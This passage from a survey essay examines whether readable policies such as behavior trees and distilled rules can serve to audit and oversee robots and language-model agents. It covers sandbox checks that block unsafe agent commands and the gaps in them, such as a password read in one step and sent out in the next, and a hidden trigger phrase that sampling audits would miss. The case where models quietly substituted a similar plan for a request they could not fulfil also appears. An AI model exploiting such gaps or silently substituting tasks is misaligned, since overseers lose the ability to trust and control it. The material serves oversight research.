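BTGenBot-2 can also repair a tree while the robot is working. If an action fails and no fallback handles the failure, the model writes a new subtree, the validator checks it, and the system inserts it. This raises the success rate but complicates an audit, because the validator checks the subtree's form but not its purpose, and an engineer who approved the original tree has not approved the new subtree.

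In *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent* (Salfity, Anderson and Pryor, 2026), the robot supplies a "contract" that lists its skills, their parameters and the permitted types of node. The contract can also include templates for common patterns, such as searching several rooms in turn. A coding agent writes the behavior tree, and software on the robot rejects it if it uses an unknown skill, a forbidden node or a parameter of the wrong type.

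They tested two language models on 60 simulated tasks of moving and fetching objects. With templates, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a valid tree at the first attempt every time, and 58 of the trees succeeded. Gemma 4, a smaller open model, succeeded on 30 tasks without templates and 50 with them. Without templates, it eventually produced 55 valid trees, but 22 failed during execution and 3 ran to the end without achieving the goal. A valid tree might fail during execution because it puts permitted steps in an impossible order, such as telling the robot to pick up an object while it is already holding one.

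A valid tree can also do something other than what the operator asked. The tree written for an instruction to pan back and forth made a real robot spin continuously. Salfity and colleagues also gave the models ten requests that the robot had no skills for. The models refused only five to seven of them, depending on the model and robot, and in most other cases wrote a valid tree for something similar. The tree for "Call the elevator" drives the robot somewhere and waits. An operator who read the tree could notice the substitution, but the validator can't detect it because it never compares the tree with the request.

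### Comments, constants and hidden logic

Hu and colleagues asked 20 graduate students in computer science to review their evolved programs. The students reported that they could understand the code and found the comments particularly helpful. But some comments are wrong. In the best lander program, a line that fires the left engine has a comment naming the right one.

The best racing program has a more serious mismatch between its comments and its code. One line adds 0.05 to the throttle, and its comment describes a gradual increase on straights. But the program resets the throttle to zero at every step, so above a low speed the line always gives 0.05. In a bend that calls for a steering value of 0.6, another line sets the throttle to 0.4, and its comment says this reduces the throttle. The car therefore gets eight times as much throttle in the bend as on the straight. The program still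 drives well, so the simulator's score did not lead the search to correct the comments.

Constants can also hide assumptions. The racing program counts a pixel as track if its brightness is between 60 and 200, whatever its color. The grass has a brightness of about 204, so the program would count it as track if the picture were only 2 percent dimmer. A reader can't tell this from the number 200 alone.

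Like evolved trees, these programs can contain unused code. The steel program has a branch, labeled as conservative, that splits the last reduction into two passes. This branch can never run because an earlier rule handles every case it was meant for, so a reader who trusted the label would think the program is more cautious than it is.

The evidence on whether evolution shortens programs is mixed. Guo and colleagues write that the longer search cut the code from 80 lines to 59, but their results table gives 30 to 50 lines for the shorter search. Siboni and colleagues found that better steel programs tended to be longer.

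Decision logic can also end up outside the part that people are supposed to read. Berenz, Kim and Schölkopf (2026), in *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models*, had a coding agent program a humanoid robot to greet visitors and to guard a place. The agent wrote the behavior tree as a short script and its leaves as Python modules. Without design guidelines, it put about half of the decision logic in the modules, where a reader of the script would miss it. With guidelines from an expert, it put four times as much of the logic in the script as in the modules. Code can also differ from the plan it implements. In *RL-LLM-DT* (2024), a language model that translated a decision-tree plan into Python added a protective step that was not in the plan. The paper describes this as an improvement, but an auditor who read only the plan would not know about it.

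Bashir, Bowling and Lelis proposed measuring a program's readability with language models instead of asking people. One model explains the program in ordinary language, and another tries to rebuild it from the explanation alone. The score is how closely the rebuilt program behaves like the original. In tests on policies for a real-time strategy game, deliberately obscured programs scored lower than the originals, as they should.

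The measure is practical to apply to every program in a search, but it tests whether an explanation preserves the program's behavior, not whether a reader would notice a fault. An accurate explanation of the steel program would lead to a copy that also stalls at 5.400015 millimeters, so the program would still get the highest score.

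## Reading tests: can people follow these policies?

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis used language models in place of human readers. Experiments with people usually measure simulatability, which is how well participants can work out what an agent will do from its policy and a given situation.

### Tracing a policy by hand

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) gave 15 people three policies for CartPole: a decision tree, a decision list and a small neural network. The participants worked out what each policy would do in five states of the cart and pole. The researchers timed them, then asked them to rate how clear and usable each policy was.

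The participants were significantly faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both significantly higher. The published results do not include the number of correct answers, so they do not show how well participants understood the policies.

The network was also far simpler than most neural policies. It had no hidden layer, so it was just a few weighted sums, like the MountainCar program. The researchers had reduced its weights to two possible values to make the arithmetic manageable. When the participants later saw the full weights, they said they would have given up. The experiment therefore shows that people trace a short tree faster than a short formula. Hardly anyone would try to trace a network with thousands of weights.

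### One policy in four formats

The same rules can take the form of a diagram, a program or ordinary sentences. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) tested whether the format matters, using a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway. They recruited 231 people online, who each watched four eight-second clips and picked the car's next moves from five options. Participants then answered the same questions again while looking at the car's policy, shown as a decision tree, an if-else program, text generated from a template, or a simplified and indented version of that text.

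The researchers scored the improvement as

score = Σ cᵢδᵢ (with the policy) − Σ cᵢδᵢ (without it)

where δᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and cᵢ is the participant's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. The score can range from −8 to 8. In the researchers' statistical model, the tree led the simplified text by 2.5 points and the program led it by 1.4. With the tree, people also got about 1.3 more of the four answers right than with the simplified text.

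Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program, which one participant called "functionally useless". The tree's advantage over the simplified text was smaller among people who knew less about computer science, and only 46 of the 231 participants reported any experience in the field.

Readers' opinions of a format are therefore a poor guide to how well they can use it. This weakens the evidence from the 20 graduate students in Hu and colleagues' study, who said they understood the evolved programs but did not have to predict what the programs would do.

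### Working alongside a readable agent

Being able to predict an agent's actions should help someone who works with it. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) tested this in the building game Minecraft. The simulated robot used two hand-written decision trees with four leaves each. One inferred what its human partner was doing, and the other chose the robot's action.

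In one experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions: with no explanation, with a short phrase giving the robot's current decision, and with the trees on screen and the active branches highlighted. Every two minutes, the researchers interrupted with questions. The phrase and the trees both improved people's answers about how the robot made decisions, but only the trees significantly improved their answers about what it would do next or in different circumstances.

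In a separate experiment, 30 people built a house with the robot against the clock. The 13 slower players finished significantly faster with the short phrase than without an explanation, but the trees gave them no such benefit. The 17 faster players took longer with explanations, and longer still with both trees instead of one. The researchers suspect that these players could already guess what a cooperative robot would do, so the display mostly distracted them, which would not be a problem for an auditor who can pause the agent.

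*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chestnut Chang and colleagues, 2024) paired 50 people with agents in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. There were five groups of ten, and each person played four rounds in each of two kitchens. After pruning, the agents' decision trees had only two or three leaves. One group could study the tree between rounds, and another played with the same agent without seeing its tree. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly, perhaps because players could learn the habits of such a simple agent just by watching it.

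Being able to edit the tree did help in the more complex kitchen, where a third group that could do so between rounds scored significantly higher than both groups with the fixed tree. A group with a neural partner outscored every tree group in the simpler kitchen and all but the editing group in the more complex one. But the neural partner was stronger to begin with. In simulated games before the experiment, it averaged 403 and 295 points in the two kitchens, while the trees averaged 315 and 171. The result therefore reflects how well each agent had learned to play as well as whether people could read it.

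*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also had people play Overcooked with a tree policy. The tree earned higher rewards when it predicted its partner's next move, but that does not show that the partner understood the tree.

### Behavior trees against state machines

Engineers often recommend behavior trees over state machines because they consider the trees easier to read. Dragule, Bainomugisha and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of specifying robotic missions in behavior trees and state machines*, tested this with people who might have to instruct a robot without being programmers. On a five-point scale, participants rated both forms above the midpoint for comprehension, and the difference between them was negligible. State machines scored marginally higher on overall usability. The researchers concluded that such users need basic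 training in either form.

Other evidence is more about writing policies than reading them. Paxton, Jonathan and colleagues had 35 people create robot plans in CoSTAR, a tool based on behavior trees. The participants gave it an average usability score of 73.4 out of 100.

Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, estimated readability by counting the elements in each diagram. By their formulas, a behavior tree with M actions has about 7M − 1 nodes and lines. A state machine that can recover from failures has about 5M + 4, plus another M − 1 for every state that connects to all the others, such as a recharging state that can interrupt any task. With ten actions, the tree has 69 elements and the simplest such machine has 54, but two fully connected states raise the machine's count to 72. The tree is therefore the simpler diagram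 by this measure only when at least two activities can interrupt all the others. If only the tree's nodes count, because its lines carry no conditions of their own, the tree has 35 elements, fewer than even the simplest machine. The result depends on what is counted, and only a test with readers could show which count is the better measure of readability.

### Measuring policies without readers

User studies are too slow and expensive to run on thousands of policies, so Kohler and colleagues measured the running time and size of their 40,000 distilled policies instead. The policies were linear formulas, decision trees, trees whose tests combine several features, and small neural networks. About 35,000 were for classic control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games.

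Writing the policies out as plain Python before measuring them was essential. In their original form, policies of the same kind got almost the same values even when one had many times more parameters than another, because a single library command such as "predict" hides all the computation.

Running time stands for the effort of following one decision and size for the effort of reading the whole policy, which are Lipton's two senses of simulatability. The two measures can rank policies differently. A hypothetical network with eight inputs, four hidden units and four outputs has 8 × 4 + 4 × 4 = 48 weights and uses all of them in every decision. A balanced tree with 64 leaves has 63 tests but uses only six per decision, so it is faster than the network but larger. The measurements showed the same pattern.

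No kind of policy balanced reward and simplicity best on every task. A tree did so best on Pong, and a small network did on LunarLander. On LunarLander, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward, and on Pong only the simpler ones solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that limiting complexity can help a policy generalize. None of the distilled policies solved Seaquest, which has 180 inputs, compared with 20 for Pong. Across all the tasks, the number of inputs was the best predictor of how slow or large a good policy would be.

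The two measures leave out much of what makes a policy hard for a person to follow. Most people find it harder to multiply by −30.830 than to compare two numbers, while a processor does both about as easily. Tambwekar and Gombolay's four formats contained the same tests, so a computer would do much the same work for each, yet people predicted the car's moves better with the tree than with the text. A misleading variable name can confuse a reader but doesn't slow the program. Programs with loops, like those for Karel, are also awkward to measure because their length with the loops written out can change from one decision to the next.

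Kohler and colleagues point out that their measures agree with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than formulas and networks. But those studies were about models that classify data, and nobody read the 40,000 policies to check whether the faster or smaller ones were easier to follow.

### Predicting an action and finding a fault

In a prediction test, an answer is correct if it matches what the policy does, even if the policy is wrong. The evolved lander program contains a rule that probably fires the wrong engine when the craft drifts sideways. A participant who traced that rule and answered "right engine" would get full marks without noticing the mistake. An auditor has to think of a state in which the mistake occurs and then recognize that the action is wrong. If a fault affects one state in a thousand, a test with five random states, the number Silva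 and colleagues used, would include it only about once in 200 tries.

An experiment by Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, came closer to an audit. They asked 62 people whether a set of rules guaranteed that the blue team would win a game of capture the flag on a grid. To win, blue had to reach a flag and carry it home without running into red players, who stood still. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over time. F means that something must be true at some point in an interval, and G that it must be true throughout. A made-up example:

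```
F[0,20]  (blue is at the flag)
G[0,20]  (blue is at least 2 cells from red)
```

These rules do not guarantee a win. Blue could walk to the flag, stand there until time runs out, and still satisfy both lines. A reader who pictures a sensible player may assume that Blue returns home.

Each participant judged 30 cases and earned 67 cents for every correct answer. They chose from three answers: the rules guarantee a win, no plan can satisfy the rules, or some plan satisfies them and still loses. On average, participants got 45 percent right. The rules guaranteed a win in half of the cases, so giving that answer every time would have scored about 50 percent.

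Participants tended to say that the rules guaranteed a win. They were right more often than wrong when this was true, but wrong more often than right when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped once they had found one winning plan, although the question was about every plan the rules permitted.

Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between cases that showed the raw formula, an indented English translation, or a decision tree, although they preferred the English version. Longer or more deeply nested rules did not make a significant difference either, but all the examples were short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

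People were only slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. The 13 participants who knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques used to specify and verify systems, tended to score somewhat higher. They were also very confident, and just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

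Specifications are harder to judge than policies because a specification permits many plans, while a policy selects one action in each situation, so a reader can follow it step by step. Most participants were also new to the notation, and all were new to the task. The experiment therefore does not show that people would miss 55 percent of the faults in a behavior tree. It does show that people can misjudge a few lines of explicit rules when they have to consider every case, as an auditor of a policy must.

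Training does not remove the difficulty. In an earlier study cited by Siu and colleagues, students in a course on Z, another specification language, interpreted individual symbols correctly 89 percent of the time, logical implications 79 percent, and incomplete operations only 63 percent. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

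*A Study on the Comprehensibility of Behavioral Programming Variants* describes another experiment on finding faults, which tested whether 109 engineering students could recognize gaps between a program and its stated requirements. The study compared two variants of one programming method, so it concerns the choice of notation and does not compare readable policies with neural ones. The students also had a list of requirements to check against, but an unexpected fault may be one that nobody thought to list, such as the drone sometimes failing to land when its battery was critical.

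### Graphs of what a neural policy did

Researchers can record a neural policy's behavior and summarize the recordings instead of replacing the policy with rules. *Behavior Graphs* (Bauer, Thumm and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this for robot arms. A behavior graph maps what the robot did over many attempts at a task and, unlike a behavior tree, does not control anything.

The program that builds the graph starts from the policy network's internal representation of each moment. It averages these representations over short stretches of time and groups similar stretches together. Each group becomes a node, such as "grasp the bowl", and a vision-language model writes its label from sample images. An arrow from node u to node v carries the weight

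w(u → v) = count(u → v) / Σ count(u → v′)

which is the share of departures from u that led to v. If the robot left "grasp the bowl" 40 times and went on to "lift the bowl" 30 times, that arrow has a weight of 0.75. Every path ends in success or failure, and the color of a node shows how often attempts that passed through it succeeded. Clicking on a node brings up the videos behind it.

The researchers tested the graphs on 18 people with three real tasks: setting a table, preparing a tray and cooking. For each task, participants examined 60 attempts and decided which additional demonstrations would improve the robot most. They used a graph for one of the first two tasks and a video browser for the other, and chose which to use for the third. The researchers had already retrained the robot with each option, so they knew how good each choice was.

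Sixteen of the 18 participants chose the graph for the third task. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the time pressure they felt at about 39 with the graph and 65 with the videos, and their effort at 38 and 61. Neither the quality of their diagnostic decisions nor their confidence differed reliably between the graph and the videos.

This task is closer to an audit than predicting a single action is, because the participants had to work out why the robot failed. In the table-setting task, for example, the robot had never seen a demonstration with the milk carton on the left of the shelf. However, every attempt was already labeled a success or a failure, and the participants chose from a short list of remedies. In the cooking task, none of the remedies made a significant difference, so the participants' choices there could not show whether they had diagnosed the failure correctly.

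One clear advantage of a behavior graph over a distilled tree is that the original network stays in control, so performance does not drop. But editing the graph does not change the robot's behavior, and the graph contains only what happened during the recorded attempts. An auditor could not use it to find out what the robot would do with an object it had never encountered, whereas the rules of a readable policy at least give an answer for every input. Bauer and colleagues compared their graphs with videos, not with readable policies, so their experiment does not show whether people would find a fault sooner with a graph or a readable policy.

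The nodes can also be misleading. When the researchers compared the program's segments with subtasks inferred from the gripper opening and closing, the match was poor, at 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with the settings they used for their other experiments. By default, the display also hides any branch that fewer than 2 percent of the attempts followed. With 60 attempts, one attempt is 1.7 percent, so a failure does not appear if no other attempt followed the same branch.

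## Language-model agents: behavior trees built from their logs

*Traversal-as-Policy* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds a tree from recordings of an agent and uses it to steer the agent. Behavior graphs also start from recordings, but they don't steer the agent. The agent is a language model with tools such as a command line, a file editor and a web browser. It writes a command, reads the output and continues until it considers the task finished. Its policy consists of the model's weights and a growing transcript, and an engineer can't tell the agent's next move by reading either.

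### From logs to a tree

The agents run on OpenHands, an open-source platform that executes every command in a sandbox and logs it. Li and colleagues split each log into steps, such as finding a failing test and opening the file it refers to. Fixed rules place a boundary between steps where the log shows that a file changed, a process started, the browser moved to another site, or the agent switched to a different kind of tool. GPT-4o then writes a short description of each step.

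Each successful run becomes a path of steps, and a program merges the paths into one tree. Its first layer has 21 branches for families of tasks, such as code editing or form filling. A new step joins an existing node only if both use the same kinds of tools and resources, their usage statistics are close, and their descriptions have similar meanings. Otherwise it becomes a new node. In this made-up example, two runs began the same way and then diverged:

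```
TESTING AND DEBUGGING
   run the failing test
      open the file named in the error
         edit the file  [check]
            run all tests -> success
      search the code for the function
         edit the file  [check]
            run all tests -> success
```

In the tree Li and colleagues describe, each path from the root to a leaf is one complete way of doing a task, and the agent moves down it one step at a time. Despite its name, this structure differs from the behavior trees in robotics. Li and colleagues describe no ticks and no sequence or fallback nodes.

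A repair stage then extends the basic tree. When a run that followed the tree fails, Gemini 2.5 Pro looks for the earliest step where a different choice might have helped. The program takes the next step from a similar successful run and adds it as a branch if the runs that succeeded earlier still succeed when replayed. Like DAgger, this stage learns from situations the tree itself led to.

### Checks learned from unsafe runs

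A run counts as unsafe if any command triggers one of the sandbox's monitors or the benchmark's safety checks, for example by writing outside the project folder, deleting a protected directory or contacting a forbidden address. The program replays an unsafe run and trims it to the shortest series of commands that still causes the violation. A language model then writes a Python function to block that situation. The program accepts the function only if it blocks every recorded unsafe case and no more than 1 percent of the harmless ones, or 2 percent if the function belongs to a single node.

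The checks run before every risky command, such as deleting a file or sending data. They use facts from the sandbox, such as the file's path, rather than the agent's summary of what it is doing, so a misleading summary can't get a command past them. Later versions of a check must still block everything that earlier versions blocked. After the repair stage, the checks blocked all 18,400 recorded unsafe situations.

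That guarantee applies only to situations already on record. The checks also use at most the last four risky commands from the current step. If an agent read a password file in one step and sent its contents out in the next, a check on the sending would have no record of the reading, though it could still block a forbidden address.

Some checks pass text to Llama Guard, a neural network that classifies content as safe or unsafe. Li and colleagues call these checks deterministic because the same input always gets the same result, but a reader can't see why the network gave that result, as they could with a Python rule.

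### Matching a step and getting unstuck

At run time, the model proposes its next step in a short phrase. A text encoder, another neural network, measures how similar the phrase is to the description of each available node. If the similarity is 0.78 or higher, the agent takes the matching node. Between 0.70 and 0.78, the agent also takes the node, but the program flags the match for later review. Below 0.70, the tree temporarily stops controlling the agent, and only the general safety checks restrict the model.

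The repaired tree also considers how often each node has led to success in similar situations:

score = similarity + 0.5 × success rate

Suppose one node has a similarity of 0.80 and a success rate of 0.4, and another has 0.74 and 0.9. Their scores are 1.00 and 1.19, so the tree picks the second node, although the first is closer to what the model proposed.

The model then writes the commands for the chosen step. It receives a list of the steps so far and a short summary of the current situation instead of the full transcript.

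If three steps in a row change nothing, or the model keeps repeating itself or running into the same check, the tree proposes the steps instead. It finds similar tasks that succeeded and computes the path to one of their endings with the lowest total weight, where each step has a weight of 1 + 0.5 × its risk level. Four harmless steps total 4 and three steps of risk level 1 total 4.5, so the agent would take the longer, safer path.

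### Results on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The agent must change the code so that a set of tests passes. These are the results with GPT-4o as the agent:

| Version | Problems solved | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 34.6% | 14 (2.8%) |
| With general safety checks only | 38.8% | 4 (0.8%) |
| With the basic tree | 50.2% | 2 (0.4%) |
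| With the repaired tree | 73.6% | 1 (0.2%) |

Most of the drop in violations came from the general checks, which need no tree. The further drop from four runs to one could be chance. The violation count is also a narrow measure, because it includes only what the monitors can detect. A patch that passed the tests but introduced a security hole would count as a safe success unless it triggered a monitor.

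The logs behind this tree came from six other benchmarks, including ones for repairing short functions and writing database queries. Neither the tree nor its repairs used any runs on SWE-bench. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues built trees from some of SWE-bench's software projects and tested them on others. The agent solved 68.8 percent of the problems with a tree and 33.2 percent without one, so knowledge of a particular project does not explain the gain.

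The result for the 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, comes from a different experiment. Li and colleagues split SWE-bench into five parts, built a tree from runs on four of them and tested it on the fifth, so the tree came from the same benchmark as the test but from different problems. The model's score rose from 14.0 to 58.8 percent.

With trees built this way, GPT-4o solved 63.1 percent, about ten points less than with the tree from other benchmarks. Logs from the same benchmark should have helped more, and the paper does not explain why they didn't. The gap is larger on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, where GPT-4o scored 87.3 percent with a tree from other benchmarks and 63.0 percent with trees from GPQA itself. An ordering of steps learned on other benchmarks seems unlikely to supply that much missing scientific knowledge.

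Part of the gain comes from the agent's shorter memory. When Li and colleagues replaced the list of steps with a transcript cut to 32,000 tokens, success fell from 73.6 to 60.6 percent. An agent without a tree could also keep such a list, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

### Where the tree applies

A run counts as covered only if the program identifies the task family with confidence, stays in that family and finds a good enough match at every step. On SWE-bench, 430 of the 500 runs were covered. On those 430 problems, the agent with only the general checks solved 171 and the agent with the tree solved 345. On the other 70, each agent solved 23. The covered problems were only slightly easier for the agent without the tree, so the tree's lead did not come from easier problems.

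An auditor can be certain that the tree covers a run only after the run is over. Even someone who has read the whole tree can't be sure it will control the next run, because a single poor match, for example at the tenth step, returns control to the model.

Li and colleagues call the tree inspectable, but they report no node count and no test in which a person inspected it. The tree has 21 branches in its first layer, and SWE-bench runs average 12.8 steps, so it must be far larger than the trees of two to four leaves that people used in the Minecraft and Overcooked experiments. The program also never merges a new step into a node that has its own safety check, so near-duplicates of risky steps can accumulate and lengthen the tree where an auditor would most want it short.

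### Compared with current agents

Newer models solve far more of these problems without a tree. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that, with only a command line, Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2 percent and Qwen 3.8 27B, a much smaller model, 86.0 percent. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 93.0 percent at about 4 cents per problem, which weakens the case for using a tree to make cheap models competent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which diagnosed failures so that the tree could be repaired, solved 54.4 percent.

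Small differences between such scores mean little. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, upgrading the software around the models and setting new token limits raised scores significantly. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6 percent of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of the audited problems, or about 82, had faulty tests. But neither issue is likely to explain a gap of more than 20 points.

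Li and colleagues did not test their tree with a model as strong as Claude Opus 5, and it might make such a model perform worse. With GPT-4o, the agent using the tree solved 192 problems that the agent with only the general checks had failed, but it failed 18 of the 194 that the other agent had solved. If a tree made Claude Opus 5 fail the same share of the problems it solves without one, the model would lose about 45 problems and could gain at most 15.

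### Sixty-two rules for parcel appeals

*Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a policy from logs of people's work instead of an agent's. At the Chinese carrier SF Express, auditors approve or reject appeals about who is liable for a damaged parcel. Software recorded two auditors working on 555 cases, and a vision-language model turned 476 of the recordings into structured records. A language model then drafted rules from these records. The researchers ran the rules on fresh cases, sorted the errors by cause (a missing rule, a wrong rule or two rules in conflict) and corrected the text. After eight rounds, the policy had 62 rules in five text files.

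Written rules made one serious fault easy to correct. Accuracy fell from 90 to 70 percent in the fifth round, and the team traced the drop to a rule that rejected any case with a certain liability code. The computer system shows the current code, which an auditor may have changed moments earlier. After the team changed the rule to refer to the auditor's words instead, accuracy returned to 90 percent. Each round used only 10 to 20 cases, so some of the change in accuracy may be due to chance.

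The version that went into service is a Python program of 1,193 lines that makes no calls to a language model. It is not a direct translation of the 62 rules, because a person wrote it separately and extended it over 22 days. Its accuracy looks less impressive beside a policy of approving every appeal:

| Test cases | Python program | Approve everything | Rejections the program caught |
|---|---|---|---|
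| 993, used to develop the rules | 79.6% | 74.6% | 39% |
| 1,462, held out | 77.3% | 76.6% | 29% |
| 894, from a recent week | 76.8% | 74.6% | 34% |
| 139, from the original recordings | 74.1% | 77.0% | 28% |

On the held-out cases, the program's lead is within the margin of error. Most of its decisions come from a single default branch, which approves the appeal when the packaging is recorded as intact and there is no strong evidence for rejection. The scores may also be too high, because the auditors whose decisions served as the correct answers saw the software's suggestion before deciding.

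Zha and colleagues also gave the 62 rules to Claude Opus 4.6 as a prompt. On the 993 development cases, it scored 69.8 percent, almost ten points below the program. They caution that this gap reflects the extra engineering in the program as well as the change from prompt to program. On the 139 cases, Claude with the rules beat the program, but Claude did best without the rules, at 82.7 percent.

The text and the program also produce different decisions. The program wrongly approved 23 of the 139 appeals. Versions of the text rules led to the correct rejection of 22 of these, usually on the principle that an earlier audit finding stands unless the appellant brings new evidence. The program lacks this rule, so an auditor who read only the text would wrongly expect it to reject these appeals.

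The program's documentation was also out of date. It described a language model as handling under 1 percent of cases, but the model never ran because the default branch decided every remaining case first. When Zha and colleagues sent those cases to Claude instead, accuracy fell by 1.0 to 4.3 points.

When a practitioner replaced the 62 rules with a four-rule decision tree, average accuracy across five language models fell from 78.9 to 66.8 percent.

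### A policy tree for a shared kitchen

Co-π-tree, the system in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, uses GPT-4o to write and revise a policy made of two trees. In Overcooked, one tree predicts what the partner will do, and the other selects one of six actions, such as picking up an onion. GPT-4o translates both trees into Python, and the program plays a game. GPT-4o then reads the game log, picks one branch to change and writes a new version, which replaces the old one only if it scores at least as well. After ten rounds, the program plays without calling GPT-4o.

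With other AI partners, the policy scored higher than every neural policy in nine of ten combinations of kitchen and role. It also made decisions 97 percent faster than two agents that consult a language model as they play. However, the policy used hand-written code to move the cook around the kitchen, while the neural policies had to learn this skill. The comparisons of robot swarms had the same confound.

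The paper prints one tree before and after repair to show how easy it is to inspect. Three edits raised its score from 160.0 to 186.7. But under one of those edits, a cook holding a dish is supposed to pick up an onion when every pot is idle. The game allows that only with empty hands, and the repair prompt lists this mistake as an example to avoid. The Python code or the movement code may intercept the impossible action.

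The repaired tree also contains nine rules that probably never run. A cook can hold an onion, a dish, soup or nothing, and the first four rules for choosing an action cover all of these cases. The nine rules come after those four, and the prompt for the Python code specifies an if/elif chain, in which only the first matching rule runs. Six of the nine are the rules that respond to the partner's current predicted action. A careful reader can find both faults, but the automatic repairs kept them because the score went up.

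### What stayed in the language model

Once the parcel and kitchen policies are running, a language model makes no decisions. The parcel program gives a verdict and a category, and the kitchen program picks one of six actions. Both still depend on components outside their readable rules. The parcel program gets part of its evidence from image-analysis and detection services, and the kitchen program relies on the movement code.

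Much less of the software agent became readable. The tree limits which kinds of step can come next, and its Python checks specify which commands are forbidden. But the node the agent takes depends largely on the model's proposal, which a text encoder matches to a node. The model also chooses the files, fills in each command's arguments and writes the code. The hybrid tree for network defense had a similar division of labor.

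Even with trees built in the same way, success on SWE-bench varied by model. Llama 3 8B solved 46.4 percent of the problems, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking 58.8 percent and GPT-4o 63.1 percent. All three models could pass through a node labeled "edit the file", but one edit might correct the fault while another only hid it, and an auditor would have to read the patch to tell which.

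## Is distilling an agent into a readable policy workable oversight?

Li and colleagues' tree left most of the software agent's decisions to a language model. People usually hope for more from readable policies. They hope an engineer can distill the agent into rules, check the rules, and then know what the agent will and won't do. The engineer can conclude this from the rules only if five premises hold.

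1. The readable rules control the agent. If they only describe a neural network, checking the rules does not check the agent.
2. The terms in the rules refer reliably to the world. If a detector reports "path clear" when the path is blocked, the robot follows a correct rule into the obstacle.
3. The policy is small enough to check. Otherwise a fault can go unnoticed in a branch that nobody reads, or a solver may never finish. Even short rules can mislead people, who judged a few lines of temporal logic correctly only 45 percent of the time.
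4. Someone can state the properties that matter. A solver proves only what an engineer asks it to prove. The best steel-rolling program passed its safety proofs and still stalled.
5. The policy performs well enough that people will use it. If it doesn't, they will run the neural policy instead, and the audit will have covered an agent that nobody deploys.

Satisfying one premise can mean violating another. VIPER's tree for HalfCheetah nearly matched the network it was distilled from, but it needed 9,757 nodes. The cyber-defense tree is short because neural networks in its leaves handle much of the task, so its labels are only as reliable as those networks.

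### Readable from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case for putting the readable model in control. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should design interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes, which is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm. Rudin's examples come from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision, where a model typically judges one case at a time. An agent's actions also change what it faces next, so a small error in an explanation can grow over an episode.

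In Rudin's terms, a distilled tree that controls the agent is an interpretable model, even though it learned from a network. Rudin's argument still raises the question of why anyone should train the network at all. SYMPOL trains its trees directly, but they performed far worse than a network on lunar landing.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also challenges the idea that readable models must perform worse. It questions whether a black box is ever needed for a high-stakes decision, meaning one where a single error could be too many, and recommends always aiming for an interpretable model that is just as accurate. It says that most people who use machine learning don't try to build one.

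The complaint is fair, and small programs did match neural policies on Pong and several other games. But the distilled trees did much worse than neural policies on the two-legged Walker2d, and no small policy of any kind solved Seaquest. Evolved programs can play simple games from the screen image, but no known set of readable rules can interpret an arbitrary email or photograph as well as a neural network. For agents that must interpret such inputs, nobody has built the equally accurate readable model that the argument requires.

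### What three million agreements prove

As long as a network controls the agent, the value of a tree that describes it depends on fidelity, which researchers measure by sampling. Let p be the true share of situations in which the tree and the network choose different actions. The probability that they agree on all of n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. A run of n agreements rules out, at 95 percent confidence, every p for which that probability is below 0.05. The largest p that remains satisfies

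(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Three million agreements with no disagreements are therefore consistent with a disagreement rate of one in a million. A policy that acts ten times a second, like the e-puck's, makes 864,000 decisions a day. At that rate of disagreement, it would depart from its description almost once a day.

The samples must also be independent, and consecutive steps of one episode are not. If each episode lasts 200 steps and only whole episodes are independent of each other, three million decisions amount to 15,000 independent samples. The bound is then 3/15,000, so as many as one episode in 5,000 could contain a disagreement.

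A more serious limit is that the bound covers only situations drawn in the same way as the samples. For example, a network might behave differently whenever a certain phrase appears in its input. If the phrase occurs in one of every ten million ordinary inputs, three million samples have a 74 percent chance of missing it. But an attacker who knows the phrase can include it in every input.

Proving something about the tree does not tighten the bound. Suppose a solver proves that the tree never takes an unsafe action, and the tree agrees with the network on all three million samples. Then the network took no unsafe action in those samples either, so its rate of unsafe actions is at most about one in a million, at 95 percent confidence. But testers who can recognize an unsafe action would get the same bound by running the network on the same samples without the tree. A description is more useful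 for choosing which situations to test next, as when the tree exposed the Pong agent's shortcut.

### Extracting an algorithm from a network

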